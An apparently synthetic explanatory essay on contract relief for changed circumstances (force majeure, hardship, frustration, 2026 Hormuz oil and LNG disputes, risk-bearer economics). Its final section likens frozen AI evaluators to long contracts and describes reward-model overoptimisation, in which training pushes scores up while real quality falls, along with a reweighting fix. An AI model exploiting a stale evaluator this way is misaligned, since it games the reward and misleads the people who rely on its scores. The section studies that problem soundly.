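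## Clauses the parties write for themselves

Traders who do not want to rely on frustration or a judge's view of hardship write their own rules for changed circumstances. A force majeure clause excuses or suspends performance when a defined event outside a party's control prevents or hinders it. A hardship clause usually requires the parties to renegotiate when performance becomes too burdensome. National laws differ on both situations, so the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, publishes model clauses, currently ICC (2020), that work in much the same way under any of them.

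### The parts of a force majeure clause

Suppose a seller has promised to ship fertiliser in May from a port that a war then closes. Under the ICC's longer model clause, the seller must prove that the closure was beyond its reasonable control, that it could not reasonably have foreseen the closure when it signed, and that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the effects.

The clause also lists events, including war, embargo, sanctions, government orders, epidemics, fire, general strikes and long breakdowns of transport or energy. A listed event is presumed to have been unforeseeable and beyond the seller's control unless the buyer proves otherwise. The seller must still prove that it could not overcome the problem. If the contract allowed shipment from a second port that stayed open, the seller would probably fail to prove this.

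The event must also affect performance in the way the clause requires. The ICC's wording covers an event that "prevents or impedes" performance, which the ICC intends as a lower threshold than impossibility. Many contracts are stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Paper Versus Physical* (2026), a law firm's guide to force majeure in the oil trade, a clause that requires prevention is hard to satisfy, and extra cost or lower profit will not ordinarily be enough. A clause that covers hindrance or delay is easier to satisfy.

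The event must also have caused the breach. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, advises that a party cannot use force majeure to escape liability for a breach that would have happened anyway. If the seller's factory had made no fertiliser that spring, the closed port would not excuse the seller. Under the ICC model, a seller who blames a haulier must show that the haulier also faced an event that meets the clause's conditions.

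The seller must give notice without delay. If it does, relief runs from the time the obstacle stopped it from performing. Otherwise, relief starts only when the notice arrives, so a seller that first mentions the closed port in July is liable for the missed shipment in May. The ICC designed this rule to stop parties from claiming force majeure only after the other side complains.

While the obstacle lasts, the seller owes neither fertiliser nor damages, and the buyer may suspend payment for what it is not receiving. The seller must take all reasonable measures to limit the disruption and must tell the buyer when the obstacle ends. Either side can terminate if the obstacle lasts more than 120 days, or sooner if the delay has deprived them of most of what they could expect from the contract. A party that received a benefit before termination must then pay the other the value of that benefit.

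The clause gives relief earlier and in smaller amounts than frustration does in English law. The 120-day limit also solves a problem that troubled Lord Reid in the case about delayed house-building, where nobody could say which day a slowly worsening shortage had ended the contract.

### Substitute performance in RTI v MUR

Most force majeure clauses require the affected party to make reasonable efforts to overcome the event, and English courts usually imply that requirement if the clause omits it. In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided the less obvious question of whether those efforts include accepting something the contract does not provide for.

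MUR, a Dutch shipowner, had agreed to carry about 280,000 tonnes of bauxite a month from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. On 6 April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows explained in the judgment that the sanctions did not forbid the payments, but an American bank would probably have delayed each one while it investigated. On 10 April MUR sent a force majeure notice and stopped providing ships. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs, but MUR refused.

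MUR resumed providing ships on 25 April, after the American authorities had temporarily relaxed the restrictions. From then on it accepted euros, which its bank converted. RTI had hired seven replacement ships in the meantime and claimed their cost. The contract covered restrictions on money transfers, but only if the affected party could not overcome them "by reasonable endeavors".

The arbitrators ruled for RTI because the euros would have cost MUR nothing. A High Court judge reversed them, and the Court of Appeal restored their decision by two votes to one. Lord Justice Males, in the majority, thought the purpose of the payment terms was to put the right number of dollars in MUR's account at the right time, which RTI's offer would have done. Lord Justice Arnold dissented. He thought that if a contract required goods to be carried to port A, and port A was on strike, the party relying on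 the strike could refuse an offer to use port B, even if port B was just as close to the goods' final destination, because the contract named port A.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for MUR. It reasoned that the duty to make reasonable efforts exists to keep the contract going on its own terms, which required payment in dollars. Parties are free to refuse a different performance, and they do not give up a valuable right unless the contract makes that clear. The judges also wanted a rule that traders could apply easily, whereas RTI's view would require a party to work out during a disruption whether a substitute would achieve the same result and cause no harm.

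Shaw-Mellors, in *"Reasonable Endeavours" Obligations in Force Majeure Clauses*, welcomed the decision. The argument from certainty is strong here, because MUR's contract gave a party only 48 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, to send a force majeure notice or lose its claim. But the result was also wasteful, because RTI had to pay for seven ships when MUR refused euros that would have reached its account as dollars. The rule also applies whatever the motive, so it could protect a shipowner that refused the euros because its ships could earn more elsewhere. Parties who want a different result can write a clause requiring each to accept any substitute that leaves it no worse off.

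### Hardship clauses

The ICC's hardship clause closely resembles the UNIDROIT rules on hardship, but its test is whether performance has become "excessively onerous". The party seeking relief must also prove that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the event or its consequences. Both sides must then negotiate new terms within a reasonable time.

The clause requires the parties to negotiate, but they may not agree, so the ICC offers three options for what happens if the talks fail. The parties choose one when they sign. The factory in the earlier example sells steel pipe for €1,000 a ton, even though a change in safety rules has raised its costs to €1,800 and the market price to €1,900.

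| Option | What happens if the talks fail | Effect on the pipe contract |
|---|---|---|
| 3A | The party claiming hardship may terminate | The factory can leave without going to court first, but the buyer can later argue that it had no right to |
| 3B | Either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt or terminate | A judge could set a new price between €1,000 and €1,900 |
| 3C | Either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to terminate | The contract ends only if a judge agrees, and nobody can rewrite the price |

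Option 3A gives the factory the most bargaining power, because the buyer would otherwise pay €1,900 elsewhere and so has a reason to offer nearly that much. But if a tribunal later decides that the increase was not excessive, the factory will owe damages for every ton it did not deliver. Option 3B leaves the price uncertain because an outsider sets it. The ICC suggests that the judge ask both sides for proposals and start from those, which would at least narrow the range.

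Noerr's *Hardship clauses in international contracts during the Covid-19 pandemic* warns that arbitrators accept hardship claims only under strict conditions and usually require an unforeseeable event. The law firm expected 11 March 2020 to matter for pandemic claims, because the World Health Organization classified the outbreak as a pandemic that day. A company that signed a contract a week later would struggle to argue that the pandemic was unforeseeable.

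The ICC model clause does not set a numerical threshold for "excessively onerous". Parties can add one, preferably tied to a published price index, which a court can check more easily than the seller's own costs.

### Price reviews in long-term gas contracts

Gas companies expect prices to change over the life of a contract, which is commonly 20 years, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Crude Oil Prices* (2015). No fixed price would last that long, so the parties agree on a formula. Before the 2026 war with Iran, long-term contracts for liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates typically set the price at 12.6 to 12.7 percent of the price of Brent crude oil, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Disruption Shifts LNG Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). At 12.65 percent, a buyer pays $10.12 per million British thermal units, a measure of energy, when oil costs $80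 a barrel, and $12.65 when oil costs $100.

The formula follows the price of oil, but the buyer resells gas. If oil rises to $100 while gas in the buyer's home market sells for $9, the buyer loses $3.65 on every unit. Many contracts also make the buyer pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes the gas, so it cannot avoid the loss just by buying less.

A price-review clause lets either side ask for a new formula, typically every few years. The party asking must usually show that the market where the buyer sells its gas has changed significantly since the last review, for reasons outside either side's control. The parties then negotiate for a set period, and arbitrators decide if they can't agree. Deliveries continue throughout, and the new price often applies from the date of the request, with one side refunding the difference. In this example, arbitrators who cut the percentage from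 12.65 to 9 would bring the contract price down to the market price.

A price revision under a review clause is easier to obtain than relief for hardship. The parties expect the market to change, so the claimant does not have to prove that the change was unforeseeable, and it does not need to be facing severe losses. Only the price can be revised. European importers relied heavily on such clauses after 2008, when gas on the region's trading hubs became much cheaper than gas priced by reference to oil. Arbitrators still face the same difficulty as judges in hardship cases, though the pricing formula they set has to last only until the next review.

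A formula also depends on whoever publishes the index. In the Alcoa case, the index stopped following the company's costs. gCaptain's *Hormuz Chaos Sparks Legal Showdown Over Global Tanker Pricing* (2026) describes a more serious complaint, made in October 2026 by the commodity trader Mercuria against the Baltic Exchange, which publishes the benchmark rate for hiring oil tankers. Mercuria accused the exchange of continuing to publish the rate after the war had distorted it, because the exchange feared losing business to a competitor. If Mercuria is right, traders who used the rate to avoid arguing about prices were relying on a publisher with a commercial reason to keep publishing it.

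### Diverting oil during the Hormuz crisis

The war began on 28 February 2026 and soon stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. On 4 March the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure on all its LNG shipments (Gibson Dunn, *Commercial and Supply Chain Implications of the Gulf Conflict*, 2026). QatarEnergy had a strong case because Iran had attacked its facilities and its ships could not leave the Gulf. Other claims are more doubtful, because the same shortage raised the price of any oil that could still be loaded.

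WilmerHale explains why a seller might be tempted. The oil price in the news is usually a futures price, which traders pay on an exchange for delivery in a later month. A refinery that needs a cargo within weeks pays the physical price, measured mainly by a daily benchmark called Dated Brent. The two prices normally move together, but in early April Dated Brent reached $141.36 a barrel, more than $32 above the futures price. In early October it hit a record of about $154, roughly $45 above futures, though the gap later narrowed.

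Suppose a seller had agreed to deliver 500,000 barrels in early October at the futures price, then about $109 a barrel. It would earn $54.5 million by keeping its promise, but $77 million by selling the same oil to a desperate refinery at $154, a gain of $22.5 million. On a cargo of 600,000 barrels, the size that Law360's *How Brent Crude Oil's Dominance Could Come To An End* (2020) gives for physical Brent, the gain would be $27 million.

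If the force majeure claim failed, the first buyer could normally recover the difference between the market price and the contract price, which is the same $22.5 million. The exact figure might be disputed, since KeyFacts Energy points out that the market price of oil is hard to reduce to a single number. The seller would therefore roughly break even if it lost, apart from interest and legal costs, and keep the whole gain if it won. A seller with a 20 percent chance of winning would gain $4.5 million on average from the diversion, before those costs. A weak claim can be worth making, especially if the buyer might settle for less than its full loss. The main deterrents are the cost of a long dispute and the loss of future business.

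The clause itself makes it difficult for the seller to win. A rise in price is rarely a listed event, so the seller would have to rely on the war. It would then have to show that the war stopped it from delivering, although it had loaded the same oil for someone else. Its own decision to resell, which was within its control, caused the failure. *RTI v MUR* would not help the seller either, because the first buyer is asking only for what the contract promised. If the parties signed after the war began and the clause requires an unforeseeable event, the seller faces another obstacle, though WilmerHale allows that an escalation might still qualify.

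The seller has a better argument when the war has reduced its supply but not stopped it. Insurance Journal's *Oil Traders Lawyer Up as Hormuz Disruptions Trigger Billions of Dollars* (2026) describes a dispute over Murban crude from the United Arab Emirates, which still reached the sea through a pipeline that bypasses the strait. In mid-March the national oil company told its partners they could take only 80 percent of their remaining oil for the month. One 500,000-barrel cargo, which traders had bought and sold many times, turned out to contain 62,000 barrels. Shell, the final buyer, demanded about $35 million from a unit of PetroChina, roughly $80 for each missing barrel. But Shell had also sold the cargo earlier in the chain, so PetroChina's unit argued that Shell was responsible. Shell blamed its own supplier but, according to people familiar with the dispute, gave no evidence.

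A general cut of 20 percent does not explain why one cargo shrank by 88 percent. A company in the supply chain may have decided which customers would receive less, and a buyer would need that company's records to learn whether price influenced the choice. WilmerHale notes that in the 2022 gas crisis some LNG sellers failed to deliver cargoes and reportedly sold them on the open market instead.

It is also hard to tell who was unable to use the strait. Mercuria moved oil through it under government-brokered deals, according to legal filings reported in gCaptain's *Mercuria Lawyers Say Government Deals Got Oil Through Hormuz* (2026). A trader that claims it could not get a ship through may have to explain why it could not make a similar deal.

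QatarEnergy has since found a way to profit from a future closure of the Strait of Hormuz without breaking any contract. In late October 2026 it extended its force majeure notice to the Italian energy company Edison until the end of December. By then Edison had lost 38 cargoes and replaced 27 of them. Lawyers from Vinson & Elkins, writing in LNG Industry, connect the dispute with QatarEnergy's long-term agreements to buy LNG in the United States. QatarEnergy's chief executive called those purchases a hedge that would earn money if the strait closed again. He also said the company could not offer the American gas to its long-term customers as a backup, because their contracts specify the export terminal as well as the destination.

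The lawyers stress that the answer depends on each contract. But if the contract names a Qatari terminal, the reasoning in *RTI v MUR* suggests that the customer cannot demand American gas instead, because that would be a different performance. QatarEnergy could then sell the American gas at crisis prices while the war excused it from delivering Qatari gas. Customers can protect themselves only in the next contract, and MarineLink reports that buyers plan to ask Gulf producers for lower prices and supply guarantees.

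Existing customers may also have to wait for the gas they missed. Patricia Tiller of the law firm Bracewell (2026) explained that most LNG contracts count new deliveries towards the normal annual quantity first. Volumes that replace cargoes lost to force majeure come later, usually after any other make-up deliveries.

### Oracle's notice on Project Jupiter

Companies also send force majeure notices when they do not want to leave a contract and do not yet know whether they will need relief. JD Supra's *Force Majeure in the Shadow of the Iran War* advised clients to send protective notices under every contract at risk without waiting for certainty. This is reasonable when a late notice can reduce or destroy a claim.

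Oracle sent such a notice in September 2026 over Project Jupiter, a data centre campus under construction in southern New Mexico for the Stargate AI programme. Oracle is to be the main tenant, and the developer is a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl. The notice cited delays in securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026).

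*Oracle Cites 'Force Majeure' on Controversial New Mexico Data Center* (Natarajan, Ford and Seligson, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Oracle wanted to postpone payments if the campus failed to open in 2028 as planned. If both companies agreed that a force majeure event had affected the power supply, Oracle could start paying rent three years later. It would still have to cover other costs in the meantime and would owe rent for the full lease term once payments began.

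Even so, the delay could be valuable to the tenant. At an interest rate of 8 percent, putting off a $100 million payment for three years saves about $21 million in today's money. The landlord bears that cost and may have loans to repay before the rent arrives.

Both companies played down the notice. Oracle's spokesperson said that such notices are common in large developments, that companies often use them "to preserve contractual rights", and that they do not by themselves establish a delay. Blue Owl's spokesman said that the notice did not change the financial commitments and that the two sides remained "fully aligned". These statements are consistent with the reported terms, since the notice put Oracle's claim on record in case the power came late but did not by itself postpone any rent.

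The power supply was still uncertain a month later. On 19 October, Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that the developers had not begun building the site's own power plant because they were waiting for state regulators to decide on an air quality permit. Work on other parts of the campus continued. Four days later, Oracle announced it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts in New Mexico, according to Lopez (2026) in *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*.

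## Who bears the risk, and what bars relief

A party that wants relief for changed circumstances usually has to answer three objections, namely that it foresaw the change, accepted the risk, or caused the change itself. These objections appear in some form in the rules on impossibility, frustration and hardship, and in most force majeure clauses. The law of treaties has a version of the third, under which a state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

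Phang (1992), in *Frustration in English Law*, traces all three objections to the principle that an event within a party's reasonable control should not release that party from the contract. The principle fits a party that caused the event better than one that only foresaw it, because a shipowner who expects a war cannot stop it. The shipowner can only ask for a protective clause or a higher price, and if it asked for neither, a court has to decide what to infer.

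### Why foresight is evidence and not a bar

Fires, strikes, wars and illnesses are foreseeable in a general way, so almost no claim would succeed if foreseeability alone defeated it. The fullest modern discussion of foreseeability is in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ Worldwide Salvage & Towage Ltd* (2007), usually called *The Sea Angel*.

Tsavliris, a salvage company, had hired the *Sea Angel* for a short job after a shipping accident polluted the coast of Pakistan. The hire period had almost ended when the port authority refused to let the ship leave until someone paid for the pollution. By mid-October 2003, the authority had held the ship for about five weeks. Tsavliris claimed that the delay had frustrated the contract.

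Lord Justice Rix accepted that a foreseeable event can frustrate a contract, and older cases supported him. In *Bank Line v Capel* (1919), the government requisitioned a ship before her owner could deliver her for a year's hire. The contract dealt with government interference and gave the hirer an option to cancel, but the House of Lords held that the requisition had ended the contract. Lord Sumner reasoned that parties can provide for an event without meaning to cover every form of it. In *Tatem v Gamboa* (1939), the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War hired a ship for 30 days, and a Nationalist warship seized her after a fortnight and kept her for nearly two months. The judge assumed that both parties had expected a seizure, but not such a long one.

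Silence about a known risk is also ambiguous. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Transatlantic* that the parties may have been too busy to deal with the risk or unable to agree on it. Lord Denning went further in *The Eugenia*. He thought the only essential question was whether the parties had provided for the event, and that foresight mattered only because people who see a danger can be expected to deal with it.

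Rix therefore treated foresight as one factor among several. A judge also considers the contract's terms and setting, what both parties knew and assumed about risk, the nature of the event, and the prospects of performing after it. The more likely the event looked when the parties signed, the stronger the inference that they accepted the risk. Rix quoted a textbook standard under which foresight of an event counts heavily only if "any person of ordinary intelligence would regard [it] as likely to occur".

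Tsavliris lost because of several facts taken together. Salvage companies knew that ports sometimes detained ships unreasonably, though nobody had proved that Tsavliris foresaw this detention. Tsavliris's managing director had allowed about three months for a negotiated release. By mid-October nobody had asked a Pakistani court for help, a process that would probably have taken four to six weeks.

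Phang would give foresight more weight. He argues that frustration should be unavailable if the parties made no provision for an event that they actually foresaw or that was foreseeable to a very high degree. His rule would be easier to apply than Rix's list, but much would depend on evidence of what people were thinking, such as the executive's memo in Wirtz's thallium example. It would also treat the parties' silence as consent when they may only have been in a hurry.

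Article 79 of the UN sales convention and the UNIDROIT hardship articles make unforeseeability a formal condition of relief. But the test is only what a party could "reasonably" have taken into account, so a judge still has to decide much the same question of degree.

### How a party accepts a risk

A judge may infer from the rest of a contract that a party accepted a risk, even if the party did not do so expressly. In *The Sea Angel*, the contract made Tsavliris responsible for the permits, taxes and port dues that the ship needed to enter and leave Pakistan. The trial judge thought Tsavliris therefore bore the risk of a dispute with the port, even though the port's demand was unreasonable.

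The price can also suggest who took the risk. When a Canadian company renewed its hire of a fishing boat in 1932, it knew that it might not get a licence to use the boat. It obtained a 25 percent cut in the rate and did not ask for a clause about licences. Nova Scotia's Supreme Court concluded that the company had taken the risk. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since rates may have fallen in the Depression anyway. The judges who heard the appeal in London preferred a different ground.

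### Three licences for five trawlers

Maritime National Fish hired the *St. Cuthbert*, a steam trawler, from Ocean Trawlers for $590.97 a month. She could fish only with an otter trawl, a net that a ship drags through the water. Since 1929 Canadian law had made it an offence to leave port to fish with such a net without a licence. Maritime operated four other trawlers with the same gear.

In March 1933 the company applied for five licences. The minister replied that it could have three and asked which boats it wanted to license. It named three boats other than the *St. Cuthbert*, so from 30 April it could not legally use that ship for trawling. The next day it offered to return the ship and claimed that the contract was over. Ocean Trawlers sued for the hire, about $3,546 for the six months in dispute.

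In the Privy Council's *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), Lord Wright ruled for the owners. The company could have had a licence for the *St. Cuthbert* if it had asked for one, so its own "act and election" had stopped the ship from fishing. He called this "a self-induced frustration". He thought the company's reasons for preferring the other boats were immaterial. The judges did not decide whether the company had also accepted the risk by renewing the contract when the licensing law was already in force, though they expressed no disagreement with the Nova Scotia court on that point.

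### Two barges, one of them sunk

In July 1980 the Dutch carrier Wijsmuller agreed to move a drilling rig, the *Dan King*, from a Japanese shipyard to the North Sea for its owner, Lauritzen. The contract allowed Wijsmuller to use either of two semi-submersible barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. Wijsmuller planned to use the second. On 29 January 1981, months before the rig was due for collection, *Super Servant Two* sank in the Zaire River while unloading another rig.

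*Super Servant One* was already due to carry cargo for other customers that summer. About two weeks after the sinking, Wijsmuller told Lauritzen that it would use neither barge for the *Dan King*. The companies then agreed on a slower method with an ordinary barge and a tug, and each sued the other for the extra cost.

In *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V.* (1990), usually called *The Super Servant Two*, the Court of Appeal held that the sinking of a barge had not frustrated Wijsmüller's contract to carry a rig, whether or not Wijsmüller had been careless. Phang quotes Lord Justice Bingham's test, under which the question is whether the event was truly external or the party had "the means and opportunity to prevent" it. Wijsmüller still had another barge that could carry the rig and had chosen to send it elsewhere.

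Wijsmuller did better under the contract's cancellation clause, which covered "perils or danger and accidents of the sea" and a long list of other events. The trial judge had ruled that Wijsmuller could cancel if the barge sank without negligence, and Lauritzen did not appeal against that ruling. The Court of Appeal added that the clause did not cover a sinking that reasonable care would have prevented, because nearly every event on the list was outside Wijsmuller's control. McKendrick's *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration* concludes that a well-drafted clause can succeed where frustration fails.

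### Is a forced choice self-induced?

The fishing company could perhaps have kept the *St. Cuthbert* working by leaving one of its other boats in harbour. If so, it would have lost some income but broken no promise, and it is fair to say that its choice caused the problem.

Wijsmuller's position was harder. Suppose a carrier has two barges and has promised one to each of two customers. One barge sinks through nobody's fault. Whichever customer the carrier serves, the other can sue and blame the carrier's choice. But the sinking makes it impossible to keep both promises, so the carrier chooses only which customer goes without. The textbook writer Guenter Treitel argued on similar grounds that a party in this position should be able to perform some of its contracts and treat the others as frustrated, provided it chooses reasonably.

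Mr Justice Hobhouse, the trial judge in *The Super Servant Two*, had a better reason for rejecting that argument than the mere fact that Wijsmuller chose which contracts to perform. A carrier controls how many contracts it signs, and a customer it lets down may suffer heavy losses. If the carrier wants to be free to drop a customer, it can ask for a clause allowing that. The wording of the *Dan King* contract also supports him. If it had named only *Super Servant Two*, the loss of the barge would probably have released Wijsmuller, as the fire released Caldwell. But Wijsmuller had kept the right to switch barges, and in return Lauritzen could hold it to performing with either one.

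Another danger is that a carrier free to choose which customers to serve will sell that choice. Lord Justice Dillon noticed documents suggesting that Wijsmuller had negotiated extra fees from its other customers before finally assigning them the surviving barge. Excusing it from the *Dan King* contract would have let it collect those fees at Lauritzen's expense, much as an oil seller in 2026 could gain by declaring force majeure and reselling the cargo.

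These are good reasons to put the risk on the carrier, but they do not show that it caused the shortage. The difference matters for other suppliers. McKendrick's *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses* points out that a seller that loses part of its supply will probably be in breach towards every customer it cannot fully serve, unless it has a suitable clause. The American rule that lets a mill divide its flour among the bakeries avoids this result, and Phang suggests that Parliament should consider something similar. But a barge cannot usefully be divided between two customers. Treitel proposed ranking the customers by the dates of their contracts, which would work for barges and would leave the carrier no choice between customers that it could sell. Phang objects that this would make the outcome more certain but less fair, because the last customer to sign may have the most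 to lose.

### The superior risk bearer

In *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977), Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield proposed an economic rule under which such losses fall on the "superior risk bearer", the party that could have prevented the event or insured against it more cheaply. The court should refuse relief if that party asks for it, and grant it if the other party does. They applied the same test to all the doctrines, and *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* quotes their view that there is "no functional distinction" between impossibility and frustration cases on one side and impracticability cases on the other.

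The reasoning is that two well-informed parties would have agreed to this in advance, because it makes the contract cheaper for both. Suppose a workshop is building a special oven for a bakery. There is a 2 percent chance that a fire will destroy the oven before delivery, and the delay would cost the bakery £500,000 in profit. The expected loss is therefore £10,000. Sprinklers, which only the workshop can install, would cut the chance of a fire to 0.5 percent and the expected loss to £2,500.

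The bakery can document its own profits, so its insurer charges £12,000, which is 20 percent more than the expected loss. The workshop's insurer knows little about the bakery and charges £20,000, which is double the expected loss. If the bakery bears the risk, it pays the £12,000, and the workshop has no reason to install sprinklers for the bakery's benefit. If the workshop bears the risk, it will compare the £20,000 premium with the combined cost of sprinklers and the lower premium it would pay with them.

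| Cost of sprinklers | Total if the workshop bears the risk | Total if the bakery bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | £4,000 + £5,000 = £9,000 | £12,000 |
| £8,000 | £8,000 + £5,000 = £13,000 | £12,000 |

The workshop is the superior risk bearer if sprinklers are cheap, so the fire should not excuse it. If they are expensive, the bakery is the superior risk bearer and the court should release the workshop.

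To apply this rule, a judge would need the price of the sprinklers, the chance of a fire with and without them, and two insurance quotations, all as they stood when the parties signed. Changing only one of these figures reversed the answer. Probabilities are even harder to prove in court than the seller's costs in the 127 percent example that O'Keefe takes from Craswell. As in hardship cases, each side would also have a reason to slant its figures.

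The rule can also support both granting and refusing the excuse in the same case. In the example, the workshop is better at preventing fires and the bakery is better at insuring against them. When sprinklers cost £4,000, the cheapest arrangement is for the workshop to install them and the bakery to insure the remaining risk for £3,000, a total of £7,000. A court that must either grant or refuse the excuse cannot produce that result, but the parties can do so with a clause that releases the workshop only if it has installed sprinklers.

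The same conflict appears in the decided cases. Wijsmuller knew its barges and schedules, so it was better placed to prevent a shortage or keep spare capacity, but Lauritzen knew what a late rig would cost and could have insured for the right amount. Krell could let his coronation rooms again for a later procession, but Henry knew how much the view was worth to him.

There is some evidence that businesses do not ask for such a rule. Bayern (2019), in *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law*, reviewed a study by Uri Benoliel of contracts between sophisticated firms. Most of the firms kept the traditional legal default. None of those that changed it explicitly adopted the superior-risk-bearer test, which assigns a risk to the party that can bear it at lower cost, and few of their clauses seemed consistent with it. The firms that changed the default are the stronger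 evidence, because those that kept it may never have thought about it. But the firms that changed it may simply have preferred to name the risks themselves, which a supporter of the theory could accept. Even then, the test would be a better guide for drafting contracts than for deciding cases.

### Hold-up

A party may also want relief because the other side has become dependent on it. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose a parts maker must spend £6 million on tools useful only for one carmaker's model. Once it has the tools, the parts will create £10 million of value above the running costs. Under a fixed price, the maker will receive £8 million of this and the carmaker £2 million. The maker earns £2 million after paying for the tools, so it goes ahead.

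Suppose the carmaker can reopen the price after the maker has bought the tools. The maker cannot sell them or use them for anyone else, so the £6 million is gone whether or not the deal continues. If the two sides split the £10 million equally, the maker gets £5 million and loses £1 million overall. A maker that expects this will not buy the tools, and the two companies will miss out on a project that would have earned them £4 million together.

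Generous relief for changed circumstances would make such threats easier. Because markets always change in some way, a carmaker could point to weaker sales and demand new terms. Even without a winning case it could succeed, because the maker may give in to avoid a lawsuit while its tools stand idle. The three objections limit this tactic by excluding ordinary market movements, accepted risks and problems the carmaker caused. The UNIDROIT rule that a party must normally keep performing during renegotiation also limits it. But if the law never grants relief, a maker that could be ruined by an outside event may also refuse to invest, so hold-up is a reason to keep relief narrow rather than abolish it.

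### Rigid and flexible contracts in the laboratory

Flexibility can do harm even when neither side has made a special investment or broken a promise. Oliver Hart and John Moore suggested in 2008 that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. A seller expects the agreed price if the contract fixes one, but if it allows a range, the seller may hope for the top, resent getting less, and do the job less well in ways that no court could punish, which economists call shading.

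Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea on students in Zurich, with 328 participants across all versions of the experiment. In each of 15 rounds, the software put two buyers and two sellers together. A buyer wanted one unit and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete. The buyer first chose a type of contract:

- A rigid contract fixed the price in an auction, somewhere between 35 and 75 points.
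- In a flexible contract, the auction set only the lowest possible price. The buyer later picked any price from there up to 140.

After the auction, a random draw set the seller's cost at 20 points with a probability of 80 percent and at 80 points otherwise. At the high cost, the rigid price was too low for trade, and each side received 10 points instead. A flexible contract still allowed trade, at a price of at least 95. Finally, the seller chose normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

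If everyone had acted that way, competition would have pushed the auction price to 35. A buyer would then have earned 86 points on average with a rigid contract and 93 with a flexible one, and every buyer should have chosen flexibility. The students behaved differently:

| | Rigid | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |
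| Normal quality when costs were high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Buyers with flexible contracts paid more and got worse quality. They had to pay at least 75 points to get the quality that rigid contracts delivered at about 40. Half of the contracts were rigid, and that share rose from 38 percent in the first round to 56 percent in the last. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never shaded (deliberately lowered quality), and another 24 shaded under flexible contracts but not rigid ones.

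Flexibility lowered the buyers' profits but raised the sellers', so the evidence that it was wasteful is in their combined profits. If quality had always been normal, a flexible contract would have produced an average of 108 points for the pair and a rigid one 100, because the flexible contract also allowed trade when costs were high. In the experiment each produced about 96, because shading cancelled the whole advantage of being able to adapt.

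Two variations tested the explanation. In the first, Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, which left a buyer facing a high-cost seller only one price to offer. These sellers then delivered normal quality 95 percent of the time, up from 70 percent, and buyers chose rigid contracts only 37 percent of the time. The second variation replaced the auction with a random device that drew prices from the earlier results. Normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 percent, and rigid contracts were no longer significantly more profitable for buyers. Sellers apparently accepted a low fixed price more readily when competition had set it. A companion experiment, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, also found that contracts lost this effect without competition.

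The size of the effect depends on numbers the experimenters chose. The researchers acknowledge that flexible contracts would have done better if high costs had been more common. The flexible contract also let the buyer dictate the price, which hardship rules do not allow. A price set by a neutral judge might cause less resentment, but the experiment did not test that. The buyers and sellers also could not renegotiate. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, added renegotiation and informal promises, and the basic effect remained.

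## How a frozen AI evaluator goes out of date

Developers freeze an evaluator mainly to keep the system it judges from influencing the standard. Doing so carries a risk much like that of signing a long-term contract, because the standard stays the same while other things change. The judged system may start to behave in ways unlike anything in the data used to build the evaluator. The law, accepted norms and facts about the world may also change.

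New conduct by the evaluated system most resembles self-induced change. Training rewards the system for high scores and changes its outputs in the process, so the developer who runs the training causes the mismatch between those outputs and the evaluator. The change is also gradual, like the labour shortage in *Davis Contractors*, so it has no clear date. A developer could hardly ask for relief from a change it caused, but the people who rely on the scores did not cause it.

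A change in the facts is closer to frustration of purpose. Suppose an AI judge's training ended in 2021, when Elizabeth II was Queen. It can still mark a quiz about the British monarchy, just as Henry could still have used Krell's rooms, but its marks may no longer show who answered correctly.

If a regulator bans a medicine, a frozen evaluator that rewards a chatbot for recommending it will keep doing so. A change in the law like this can resemble the cases covered by the American rule on prohibition by law. Shifts in norms that happen without legislation are harder to date, and are closer to the changed circumstances of the *clausula rebus sic stantibus*.

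### How training moves outputs away from the evaluator's data

A reward model is usually trained on comparisons between pairs of answers that the system gave before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards the system for high scores from the reward model. Each update changes which answers the system is likely to give. After many updates, it produces answers that were rare in the comparisons, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. The scores keep rising while quality, as people judge it, levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

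*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not solve the problem. A reward model generally cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best approximation for the original answers. A different approximation would usually suit the later answers better, even if the developer had unlimited data.

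Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current system is likely to produce. For answers a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

(p_now(a) × p_now(b)) / (p_old(a) × p_old(b)),

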